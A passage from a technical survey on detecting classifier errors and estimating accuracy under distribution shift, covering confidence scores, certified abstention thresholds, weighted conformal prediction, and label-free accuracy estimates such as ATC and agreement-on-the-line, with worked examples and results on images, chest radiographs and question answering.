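| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 87.5 | 78.0 |

The 385 tests are also not fully independent, so the 382 successes are weaker evidence than 382 separate results would be. All but ten of the tests use corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation photographs, the same photographs Shin and Kim used to choose the weight. However, choosing a single weight leaves little room for overfitting, and the largest gains came on the natural shifts, which use other photographs.

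The gain from CANARY was larger where softmax confidence ranked ordinary validation images less well. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training show this fairly clearly. The one with a validation AUROC of 0.878 gained 0.08 points on average under shift, and the one with 0.865 gained 0.42. A team can therefore estimate from its validation data whether CANARY is worth adding. It adds about 50 microseconds of computation per image, but it needs stored features from the training set.

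CANARY cannot catch an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim report no results on medical images and leave them for future work.

Feature distances used without the softmax score are still poor at separating right from wrong predictions. Averaged over ViT-B/16's 77 tests, the Mahalanobis distance had a failure AUROC of 0.42 and a nearest-neighbour distance had 0.49, both below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. FD-Shifts had supported the same conclusion four years earlier.

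### Checking whether a prediction survives small changes

Another approach is to alter the image slightly and see whether the prediction changes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) applies six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, a brightness change, a contrast change, added noise, blur and compression. Its consistency score is higher when the predicted label stays the same and the confidence stays similar.

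On ordinary images, the score did worse than maximum softmax probability in every family of networks tested. For convolutional networks with a newly trained final layer, its failure AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for maximum softmax probability, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, where a second check would be most useful, the share of altered images that kept their label identified errors no better than chance.

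A short calculation explains much of this. If an alteration changes the predicted label, the original logit margin must satisfy:

margin ≤ √2 × (length of the change in the logits)

When the top two logits are 5 and 3, the margin is 2. The smallest change that closes it lowers the first logit by 1 and raises the second by 1, a change of length √2. So a prediction flips either because its margin was small, which the original output already shows, or because the alteration moved its logits a long way. The size of this movement could help reveal errors only if it was larger for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. Among predictions on ordinary images with similar margins, it identified errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

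Consistency of predictions across altered images did help when the confidence itself was inflated. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the consistency score had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin. Blur was the most useful alteration, with an AUROC of 0.878 on its own against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. On images that were already blurred, the consistency score's AUROC was about 0.04 lower than the margin's.

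This is hard to exploit without knowing the shift in advance. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence and measured how much consistency added on noisy images:

| Labelled data used to train the combination | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same type of noise | 0.13 |
| Other types of noise | 0.067 |
| Ordinary images only | 0.009 |
| Other families of corruption, no noise | 0.002 |

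Stable predictions can also be wrong. In a set of retinal scans, 8% of the training images showed drusen, small deposits under the retina, compared with a quarter of the test images. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other predictions. The problem was partly label shift, a change in class frequencies, and correcting for it removed about 40% of the difference between accuracy and consistency across the networks tested.

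Averaging the predictions for several altered copies of an image worked better than measuring how much those predictions agreed. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the average confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for a single pass.

### Language models on shifted questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) began research on this problem in question answering with *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. Half of their test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, such as one with questions about news articles.

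At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the other datasets. When it used its highest probability to decide which questions to answer, it could answer 48% of a mix of SQuAD and other questions while keeping 80% of its answers correct. If that score had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the model could have answered 75% of the questions at the same accuracy.

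Kamath and colleagues then trained a small second model, a calibrator, to predict whether each answer was right. The calibrator used the lengths of the passage and the answer and the five highest probabilities. It was trained on examples from SQuAD and a third dataset that was not in the test. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 56%.

The calibrator had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from SQuAD, or when none did. The model's probabilities ranked answers reasonably well within each group, but the same probability corresponded to different accuracy in the two groups. For example, a threshold of 0.65 would accept an unfamiliar question with confidence 0.7 and a 55% chance of a right answer, but reject a SQuAD question with confidence below 0.65 and an 80% chance. The test procedure therefore includes a mixture of the two groups as well as a separate sample of each.

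Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues found in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) that confidence can also get worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones within the new data. They tested Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, on short factual questions without access to documents. After the model proposed an answer, they asked it whether that answer was true and used the difference between its logits for "True" and "False" as the confidence score. They used 500 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, to convert the score to a probability. They then tested it on another 2,000 TriviaQA questions and, with no further adjustment, on 500 from NQ-Open, which contains questions that people typed into a search engine.

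Terven and colleagues also trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's TriviaQA answers, each marked right or wrong. The error rates below use a threshold of 0.65.

| Measure | Score | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | Model's own judgement | 0.779 | 0.648 |
| Failure AUROC | Trained selector | 0.852 | 0.787 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | Model's own judgement | 23.0% | 63.2% |
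| Error rate among accepted answers | Trained selector | 16.2% | 45.7% |

If the probabilities had stayed calibrated, at most 35% of the accepted answers would have been wrong. The selector ranked answers on NQ-Open slightly better than the model itself ranked them on TriviaQA, yet nearly half of the answers the selector accepted on NQ-Open were wrong. A selector can therefore rank answers well and still have an unsuitable threshold. Under the study's scoring rule, which penalises mistakes, both methods scored lower on NQ-Open than a system that never answers.

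The error rates are probably too high, because a computer marked an answer wrong if it did not match a listed one. A reviewer checked 150 responses and found 40 correct answers that the computer had rejected, split almost equally between the two datasets. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of response, so it cannot be used to calculate a corrected error rate. With the reviewer's labels, the selector still did better than the model's own judgement on both datasets.

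More elaborate scores have the same problem with language models as with images. Some methods train a probe, a small model that uses the language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes worked well on questions like those in their training data but mostly failed on others. Only one beat maximum softmax probability on shifted questions. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same target answers in nearly opposite orders.

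How well confidence separates right from wrong predictions also depends on which of the model's probabilities go into the score. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes models that pick out names, such as those of companies, and return them in a fixed format. On tweets, the probability of the whole output averaged above 0.9 even when the answer was wrong, because most of the output was punctuation and labels that were easy to predict. The probability of the extracted names alone tended to separate right from wrong answers better when the text was very different from the training data.

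On hard enough questions, confidence scores may not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports a failure AUROC of about 0.5 on difficult biomedical questions. At that value, answers above a confidence threshold are about as likely to be wrong as those below it, so neither recalibration nor a stricter threshold can help.

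## Carrying an acceptance threshold over to new data

Even a score that ranks predictions well needs a threshold, and developers usually choose one on validation data to meet a target error rate. A statistical bound can guarantee that the threshold meets the target on new data from the same distribution. After a shift, that guarantee no longer applies, and the error rate can be far above the target even if the ranking has hardly changed.

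### Certifying a threshold

In the earlier example, the invented chest-scan classifier accepts 800 of 1,000 validation predictions with 24 errors, a selective risk of 3%. The true rate at the first hospital could be higher. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the error rate p at which so few errors would be unlikely:

P(24 or fewer errors among 800 predictions, each wrong with probability p) = 5%

The solution is p = 4.2%, so the developers can be 95% confident that the selective risk at the first hospital is at most 4.2%. This certifies the threshold for a target of 5% but not for 4%.

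The calculation assumes that they fixed the threshold beforehand. Keeping the best of many thresholds flatters the result, as hyperparameter tuning does. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, uses a standard procedure that allows for this:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds using separate data.
2. On fresh labelled examples, count the accepted predictions and the errors at each threshold.
3. Compute an upper limit for each threshold, dividing the 5% chance of a mistake by the number of rules compared.
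4. Among the thresholds whose limit is within the target, choose the one that accepts the most predictions.

Gogulapati applied this method to a network with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The comparison covered 315 rules (five scores, 21 thresholds and three sample sizes), so each upper limit on the error rate had to hold with about 99.98% confidence. With entropy as the score and a 5% target, the chosen threshold accepted 846 of 1,000 labelled images, and the network misclassified 15 of those. The upper limit on the error rate among accepted images was 4.03%, compared with about 2.7% if a single threshold had been fixed in advance. On the 10,000 test images, the threshold accepted 84.8% of predictions, and 2.05% of those were wrong.

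With fewer labels, the limits are looser, so the certified threshold has to be stricter. Coverage fell to 80.6% with 500 labelled images and to 70.8% with 250. With 250, no threshold could be certified to meet the 5% target on a weaker score based on the distance between an image's features and the centre of its predicted class. These tests used no shifted data.

### The step that a shift breaks

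The binomial calculation uses a single error rate p for accepted predictions, and the certificate assumes that new predictions have the same p. Suppose that the 800 accepted scans consist of 740 easy ones with 12 errors and 60 hard ones with 12 errors. At the second hospital, half the scans are hard. Even if the classifier accepts the same share of each group, with the same error rate in each, the mix of accepted scans changes:

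| Per 1,000 scans | Easy scans accepted | Hard scans accepted | Errors among accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 740 | 60 | 24 | 3.0% |
| Second hospital | 411 | 300 | 67 | 9.4% |

The limit of 4.2% is still correct for the first hospital, but the second hospital's error rate is 9.4%, more than twice the limit. Labelling more scans from the first hospital would not help, because it would move the limit closer to 3% and further from 9.4%.

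### Chest radiographs at two new sites

The same problem appears in real hospital data. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each radiograph, the networks classified up to 12 findings as present or absent, which gave 303,768 decisions per network.

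The team used NIH validation data to choose a threshold for each finding, picking the one with the best F1 score, a measure that balances missed findings against false ones. They then used the same thresholds at the other sites. These thresholds apply to the probability of disease rather than to confidence, but they depend on the source data in the same way.

The AUROC in the next table measures how well the networks rank radiographs with a finding above those without it, not how well they detect their own errors. The figures are averages over the findings that both sites share.

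| Comparison | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH to Stanford, 8 findings | 0.857 to 0.824 | 0.844 to 0.803 |
| NIH to Hanoi, 10 findings | 0.829 to 0.893 | 0.817 to 0.886 |

The models still ranked the radiographs mostly well, but the old thresholds no longer worked. For edema, or fluid in the lungs, DenseNet-121's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it flagged one of 121 cases. Its AUROC for edema fell only from 0.91 to 0.83. ViT-B/16 flagged none of the 121 cases, with an AUROC of 0.76. If the scores of all radiographs fall by a similar amount, their order stays mostly the same, but few of them still reach the old threshold.

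ViT-B/16's sensitivity for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, instead rose from 0.495 at NIH to 0.700 at Stanford. Applying the same correction to every threshold would therefore not have worked.

This is not a pure covariate shift. The NIH labels came from automated searches of written reports, whereas panels of three or five radiologists agreed on the labels at the other sites. The same radiograph could therefore have different labels at different sites, which changes p(y|x). Cleaner labels may also explain part of the improvement in Hanoi. Disease frequency also differed, with edema appearing in 2.2% of the NIH test radiographs and 16.8% of those from Stanford.

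The higher frequency alone cannot explain the missed edema. If only the frequency had changed (pure label shift), radiographs with edema would look the same at both sites, and the same share of them would pass the threshold. Either radiographs with edema looked different at Stanford, or the two sets of labels covered different cases. The direction of the X-ray beam may have contributed. It passed from back to front in most NIH radiographs, but from front to back in most of the Stanford radiographs with a recorded view.

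Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether scores from the networks could identify false alarms, which made up 47% to 66% of all flags. The best single score was usually the decision margin, the distance in logits between the network's output and the threshold. Its failure AUROC among flagged findings ranged from 0.61 to 0.69 across the networks and sites. Keeping only the half of the flags with the largest margins lowered the share of false alarms by 6 to 14 points. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, the share fell from 56.6% to 42.1%.

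Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, added almost nothing to failure detection. The team measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to a detector that already used the margin and the agreement between the network's predictions for the original and mirrored images. The failure AUROC for flags changed by between −0.023 and +0.005, and the confidence intervals ruled out a gain above 0.011. A false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map looks as plausible as the map for a real finding.

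For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, the maps made the detector worse. At NIH, maps concentrated on the chest had been slightly more common for wrong flags, but in Hanoi they were more common for right ones, so the relationship the detector had learned was wrong for Hanoi. Refitting the detector with local labels helped it find some missed diseases, but not false alarms. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that local labels are better used to reset the thresholds and confidence scores.

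### Conformal prediction and its weighted form

A threshold makes a classifier either answer or abstain. **Conformal prediction** instead returns a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Statisticians call this frequency "coverage", which is also the term for the share of predictions accepted, so we call it **conformal coverage** here.

A common version for classifiers has three steps:

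1. For each of n labelled calibration examples, compute a nonconformity score, such as one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label.
2. For conformal coverage of 1 − α, take the kth smallest score as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. For a new input, include every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

With 99 calibration scans and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A scan with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 gets one label, and a scan with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both.

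If the new scan comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or uncalibrated, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it does not limit the error rate among sets with a single label. Suppose 20 of 100 scans get both labels and the other 80 get one, which is wrong for 10 of them. Conformal coverage is 90%, but 12.5% of the single labels are wrong. A hospital that acts only on single labels still needs a certified threshold.

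Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to covariate shift by giving each calibration example its importance weight w(x) = pₜ(x)/pₛ(x). For a new input x, calibration example i has this share of the total weight:

share of example i = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)]

The cut-off is now the smallest score for which the examples scoring at or below it have a combined share of at least 1 − α. The new input's label is unknown, so its share is assigned to an infinitely high score. If that share is larger than α, no finite cut-off is high enough, so the set contains every label. This happens when an input is common in the target but very rare in the calibration data.

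The guarantee requires p(y|x) to be the same in both distributions, and every kind of target input must be possible in the source. Developers must also know the weights up to a constant factor, which *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls the key assumption, but in practice they usually have to estimate the weights. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same weighting strategy to label shift.

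Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. Because the noise level is a number, the method produces a range of values instead of a set of labels. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data, so they knew the exact weights. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

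Coverage varied more between splits with the weights, because a few heavily weighted examples determined much of the result. A common estimate of how many equally weighted examples would be as informative is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the invented example, hard scans go from 10% of the data to 50%, so each hard scan has a weight of 5 and each easy scan a weight of 0.56. With these weights, 900 easy scans and 100 hard ones have an effective sample size of 360. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the same loss of reliability.

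### Higher accuracy, much lower conformal coverage

Without a correction, the guarantee can fail badly. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tested decision-tree models on eight tasks that involve predicting details of sales orders. Lee trained the models on orders from before February 2020, set the cut-offs using orders from February to July 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading, and tested on later orders. The table shows conformal coverage for four of the tasks, averaged over 50 training runs. The target coverage was 90%.

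| Task | Coverage, validation | Coverage, later orders | Change in coverage (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | −77.1 | +4.0 |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | −71.6 | +11.9 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | −10.6 | −8.7 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | −0.1 | −0.2 |

On the shipping task, accuracy rose by 11.9 points and the model became more confident, but coverage fell by 71.6 points. A team that monitored only accuracy and confidence would have thought the model was improving.

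Confident right answers may account for some of the coverage lost in Lee's tests. Lee's score adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the right one, so if the model gives the right label a probability of 0.98, the score is at least 0.98. With a cut-off of 0.90, the prediction set would then leave out the right label even though it was the model's first choice. In one run of the shipping task, the average score rose from 0.54 on the calibration data to 0.98 on later orders, which is consistent with this explanation. Lee describes the failing models as confidently wrong, but that fits poorly with higher accuracy.

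Importance weights would probably not have fixed this. Lee classifies the shipping task as a mixture of covariate and concept shift, although the evidence for concept shift is indirect. For three of the six inputs Lee checked, the old and new values did not overlap, so there were no suitable examples to weight. The model also relied heavily on the sales document number, which is nearly always new for a new order.

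Standard tests detected a change in the inputs on all eight tasks but gave little indication of which would fail. A model's reliance on one feature was a better warning sign, but mainly for boosted trees, which are built one after another to correct earlier errors. The choice of model also mattered. On the shipping task, another type of boosted tree lost only 1.1 points of coverage.

Lee also tried a method that adjusts the cut-off as the correct labels become known. It recovered 47.5 points on the shipping task, but each set then contained about 14 of the 45 possible labels on average. Retraining every quarter recovered 18.9 points in a single run, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

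### Robot alarms with unchanged thresholds

Conformal methods can also set the threshold for an alarm. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tests alarms for robots controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The score measures how much the predicted next movements vary across five slightly different versions of the model.

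For each group of simulated tasks, the highest score in each of 50 successful runs was recorded, and the 49th smallest of these scores became the threshold. Under familiar conditions, a successful run should then set off a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This guarantee does not limit how many failures are missed, even without a shift.

Lee and Har kept these thresholds unchanged on 12 sets of tasks with moved objects, new surroundings or altered objects. Their score separated failed runs from successful ones with an average AUROC of 0.866. The balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was 0.760.

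The gap between these two figures makes the old thresholds look more harmful than they were. If the scores of successes and failures followed normal distributions with the same spread, even the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of only about 0.78 at an AUROC of 0.866. So the old thresholds probably lowered balanced accuracy only slightly on average.

Carrying over the old threshold worked much worse in other cases. A competing score, based on the entropy of sampled movements, had an AUROC of 0.848 on one set of tasks with altered objects. By the same calculation, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.77, but the old one gave 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

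Lee and Har also set a threshold using 20 successful runs in which a real robot arm picked up a green cup, then tested it with a black cup. Across 50 runs, their score had an AUROC of 0.862 and a balanced accuracy of 0.825. A detector of unfamiliar inputs did better, scoring 0.948 and 0.908 on the same measures, but one task with so few runs is weak evidence for preferring it.

### Relabel, reweight or refuse

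The most dependable option is to label a random sample from the target and reset the threshold. This works for any type of shift, as long as the target does not change again. The bound concerns only accepted predictions, so the developers can label only scans that would pass the lowest threshold they are considering.

The sample of labelled, accepted predictions does not have to be very large. If 3% of them are wrong, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 7.6% with a sample of 100 and 4.8% with a sample of 400. If none are wrong, a sample of 59 is enough to certify an error rate of at most 5%.

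In the invented example, the old threshold accepts 711 of the 1,000 labelled scans from the second hospital, and 67 of those are errors. That is an error rate of 9.4%, which misses the 5% target. Suppose the developers had also fixed five stricter thresholds in advance, and one of them accepts 500 scans with 12 errors. To allow for the five comparisons, they calculate each threshold's upper limit on the error rate at 99% confidence. For this threshold the limit is 4.5%, so the hospital can meet its target, but only by sending half of its scans to a radiologist.

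A classifier can meet an overall error target and still fail badly on a rare disease. At NIH, a classifier that never flagged edema would be right about edema 97.8% of the time. The developers should therefore also check sensitivity for each important finding.

If target labels are unavailable and covariate shift is plausible, the developers can weight the source data instead. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach in *Certify or Refuse*. Their certificate limits the error rate among accepted answers and guarantees a minimum coverage, because a system could otherwise meet its error target by answering almost nothing.

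In one simulated setting, the certificate succeeded every time with 16,384 samples when the weights were known, but needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many, when the weights were estimated. The two procedures differed in other ways, so estimating the weights may account for only part of the increase. The estimates relied on dividing the inputs into groups and assuming a constant weight within each. Halving the gap between the required coverage and the highest achievable coverage roughly quadruples the number of labelled examples needed.

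Across 1,024 simulated settings, the certificate with known weights succeeded in 583 and the one with estimated weights in 8, and neither method issued a false certificate. A simpler method that treated its estimated weights as exact issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, but in 662 of them it was wrong significantly more often than allowed. Weighted conformal prediction issued certificates in 40 settings and failed in all 40. However, the test required control of the error rate among accepted answers, while weighted conformal prediction guarantees only average conformal coverage.

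Sometimes no certificate should be issued. Liu and colleagues tried to certify two language models on news questions using labelled questions about Wikipedia. They required each model to answer at least 60% of the questions, with at most 10% of its answers wrong. None of the 2,000 trials produced a certificate. A later check with news labels estimated that, at that error rate, one model could answer only 5% of the questions and the other 21%. More labels would not have solved this, because certification required a better model or a less demanding target. For the weaker model, the simpler method reported success in 99.9% of its trials, although about 28% of the accepted answers were wrong.

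## Estimating accuracy on new data without labels

Labels from a new hospital can be expensive, and some arrive only months later, when a patient's diagnosis is certain. Until then, developers can estimate accuracy from unlabelled scans, but only if they assume something about the shift. One approach reweights the labelled source data, and others use the classifier's own outputs.

### Reweighting the validation data

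Under covariate shift, the probability a(x) that the prediction at input x is right is the same in the source and the target. Target accuracy is therefore an average over source inputs, with each input multiplied by its importance weight w(x) = pₜ(x)/pₛ(x):

target accuracy = Σ pₜ(x) a(x) = Σ pₛ(x) w(x) a(x)

*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) derives the same result for any measure of loss. With n labelled validation examples, and rᵢ equal to 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the estimate is:

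estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) rᵢ

In the invented example, each easy scan has a weight of 0.556 and each hard scan a weight of 5. Of the 1,000 validation scans, the classifier gets 864 of the 900 easy ones and 60 of the 100 hard ones right. The estimated accuracy is (0.556 × 864 + 5 × 60)/1,000 = 78.0%, which matches the true accuracy at the second hospital.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. These 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of only 360, which suggests a margin of error of ±4.3 points. *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for survey weights, notes that the formula for effective sample size assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Here the hard scans have both the largest weights and the most variable results, so the true margin is about ±5 points. If hard scans made up only 1% of the validation data, the effective sample size would be about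 40, and half of the estimate would depend on ten scans.

Developers can make the weights less extreme, but this biases the estimate. For training, Shimodaira proposed raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024). In the example, a power of one half would increase the effective sample size from 360 to 800, but it would also raise the estimated accuracy to 87%, nine points too high. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) instead uses the distribution closest to the source among those that match selected statistics of the target. This keeps the weights from varying more than necessary, but developers have to select statistics that matter for accuracy.

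### When the weights are wrong

Reweighting cannot account for inputs that never occur in the source data. Suppose that 30% of the second hospital's scans show an implant absent from the first hospital's data, while 50% resemble the first hospital's easy scans and 20% resemble its hard ones. If the classifier is right on 30% of the implant scans, its overall accuracy is 69%. Reweighting can estimate accuracy only on the other 70% of the scans, which gives 86%. A source-versus-target classifier can reveal this problem, because it will identify many target scans as almost certainly from the second hospital.

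Estimated weights can also be unreliable. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that the variance of weighted estimates can rise sharply with the number of input dimensions. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) notes that small samples can produce enormous weights by chance. Even a moderate error changes the estimate, which would be 82.5% if the developers gave hard scans a weight of 3 instead of 5 and rescaled the weights to average 1.

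Choi's method checks a fixed set of weights using only unlabelled target inputs. The developers first list properties that should match, such as the share of blurred scans, and set a tolerance for each. After every new scan, the method computes a range of plausible values for each property at the second hospital. It confirms the weights once every range lies within the tolerance around the weighted source value. If any property's true value is out of tolerance, the developers can keep the chance of ever confirming the weights below 5%, however often they check.

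Suppose the hard scans are the blurred ones. With the faulty weights, 37.5% of the weighted source data are blurred, compared with 50% of the target data, so they would probably never pass with a tolerance of 5 points. Good weights would pass eventually, but perhaps slowly. With five properties and the simplest version of the method, confirming them would take at least 4,500 scans, or about 1,000 with a tolerance of 10 points. These figures treat the weighted source values as exact. With a limited source sample, the method has to use narrower tolerances.

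A confirmation covers only the listed properties and is not evidence about the labelling rule. Choi also describes a quicker check that multiplies the weights of the incoming scans together. The product tends to grow when the weighted source data resemble the target more than the unweighted data do. But it would also grow with the faulty weights, because they are still better than no weights.

### Estimates from the classifier's own confidence

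The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's mean confidence on the target data. This estimate is right if the classifier is calibrated on average on that data, but after a shift it often is not. A variant called the difference of confidences takes the validation accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence between the validation and target data. This accounts for any overconfidence already present on the validation data, but the estimate is right only if accuracy and mean confidence fall by the same amount.

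Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, or ATC. It has two steps:

1. On the validation data, find the threshold at which the share of predictions above it equals the accuracy.
2. Estimate target accuracy as the share of target predictions above the same threshold.

For example, if 92.4% of validation predictions are right and 92.4% have a confidence above 0.71, the threshold is 0.71. If 80% of target predictions have a confidence above 0.71, the estimated accuracy is 80%. The threshold only has to make the number of validation predictions above it match the number that are right. Some predictions above it will be wrong and some below it will be right, so it cannot replace a failure detector's threshold.

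ATC works only if the share of low scores still matches the share of errors on the new data. Garg and colleagues prove that it does for a simple linear classifier with one reliable feature and one misleading feature, provided that only the link between the misleading feature and the label changes. If the range of the reliable feature also narrows, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

All these methods fail on the invented classifier, which gives confidence 0.90 to every hard scan and also to many easy ones:

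| Method | Estimated accuracy at the second hospital |
|---|---|
| Weighting by type of scan | 78.0% |
| Weighting by confidence score | 91.3% |
| Mean confidence | 91.3% |
| Difference of confidences | 91.3% |
| ATC, with ties broken at random | 90.1% |
| True accuracy | 78.0% |

Weighting by confidence score fails because it treats all scans with confidence 0.90 as interchangeable, even though some are harder to classify than others. Identifying the harder ones requires information from the images, because their scores are the same.

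Garg and colleagues compared these methods on real data. They also tested estimating accuracy as the share of inputs on which two separately trained networks agree. The table shows the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after temperature scaling on source data.

| Target data | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | Weighting by confidence | Agreement of two networks | ATC |
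|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| *WILDS* satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| BREEDS living things, familiar varieties | 10.5 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| BREEDS living things, new varieties | 26.1 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row, but its error of 11 points on new varieties is too large for most decisions. Its error also depends on the choice of score. On corrupted ImageNet images, the error was 4.9 points with negative entropy, the score used in the table, and 2.5 points with maximum softmax probability. A developer without target labels would not know which score to choose.

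These methods remain standard baselines, for example in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026). A recent improvement fits a separate threshold or temperature for each predicted class, because classifiers tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 197 shifts in three image classification tasks, including skin lesions photographed at different institutions. Fitting by class reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 points to 3.5. A combination of several such methods had an error of 3.1 points, against 4.9 for the best existing method, but the team chose a different combination for each task and metric, which may make the result look better than it is.

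Other performance measures were much harder to estimate. The combined method's average error was 15.8 points for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision, the share of positive predictions that are right. Li and colleagues designed the method for changes of scanner, protocol or site, and advise against relying on it when the patient population or the labelling standard changes. Their warning applies to the invented second hospital, because its patients are older.

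### Agreement among several networks

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) get more out of agreement by comparing many networks. For each pair, they measure how often the two networks agree on source data and on target data. They convert these shares with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b. Then they apply the same line to accuracy:

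Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, for example, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original images, this line predicts 88.6% accuracy on the new ones, while the line fitted to the networks' true accuracies predicts 87.9%.

Nobody has fully explained why the two lines should match, and they did not match for other kinds of model, such as random forests. But the method can be checked without labels. In tests by Baek and colleagues, whenever the agreement points lay close to a line, the accuracies did too. The table gives the R² of the line fitted to the agreement points, where 1 is a perfect fit. The last two columns give average errors in percentage points. The agreement method in the table is a refined version that also uses each network's own agreement with the others.

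| Shift | R² of agreement line | Error, agreement | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt set | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife, new camera sites | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Developers could have known from the low R² values not to trust the method's estimates on Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs. A high R² is a less reliable sign that the estimates are accurate, since the error on CIFAR-10.2 was 3.9 points despite a high R². The method needs at least three networks, but they can be versions of one network saved during training. Using saved versions raised the error to 2.2 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set and 3.6 on the rebuilt ImageNet set. A hospital that has bought a single finished classifier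 cannot use the method.

Networks trained on the same data may also make the same mistakes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that accuracy estimates based only on the evaluated model become unreliable under shift, so it also uses predictions from a separate foundation model.

### Predicting accuracy from the size of the shift

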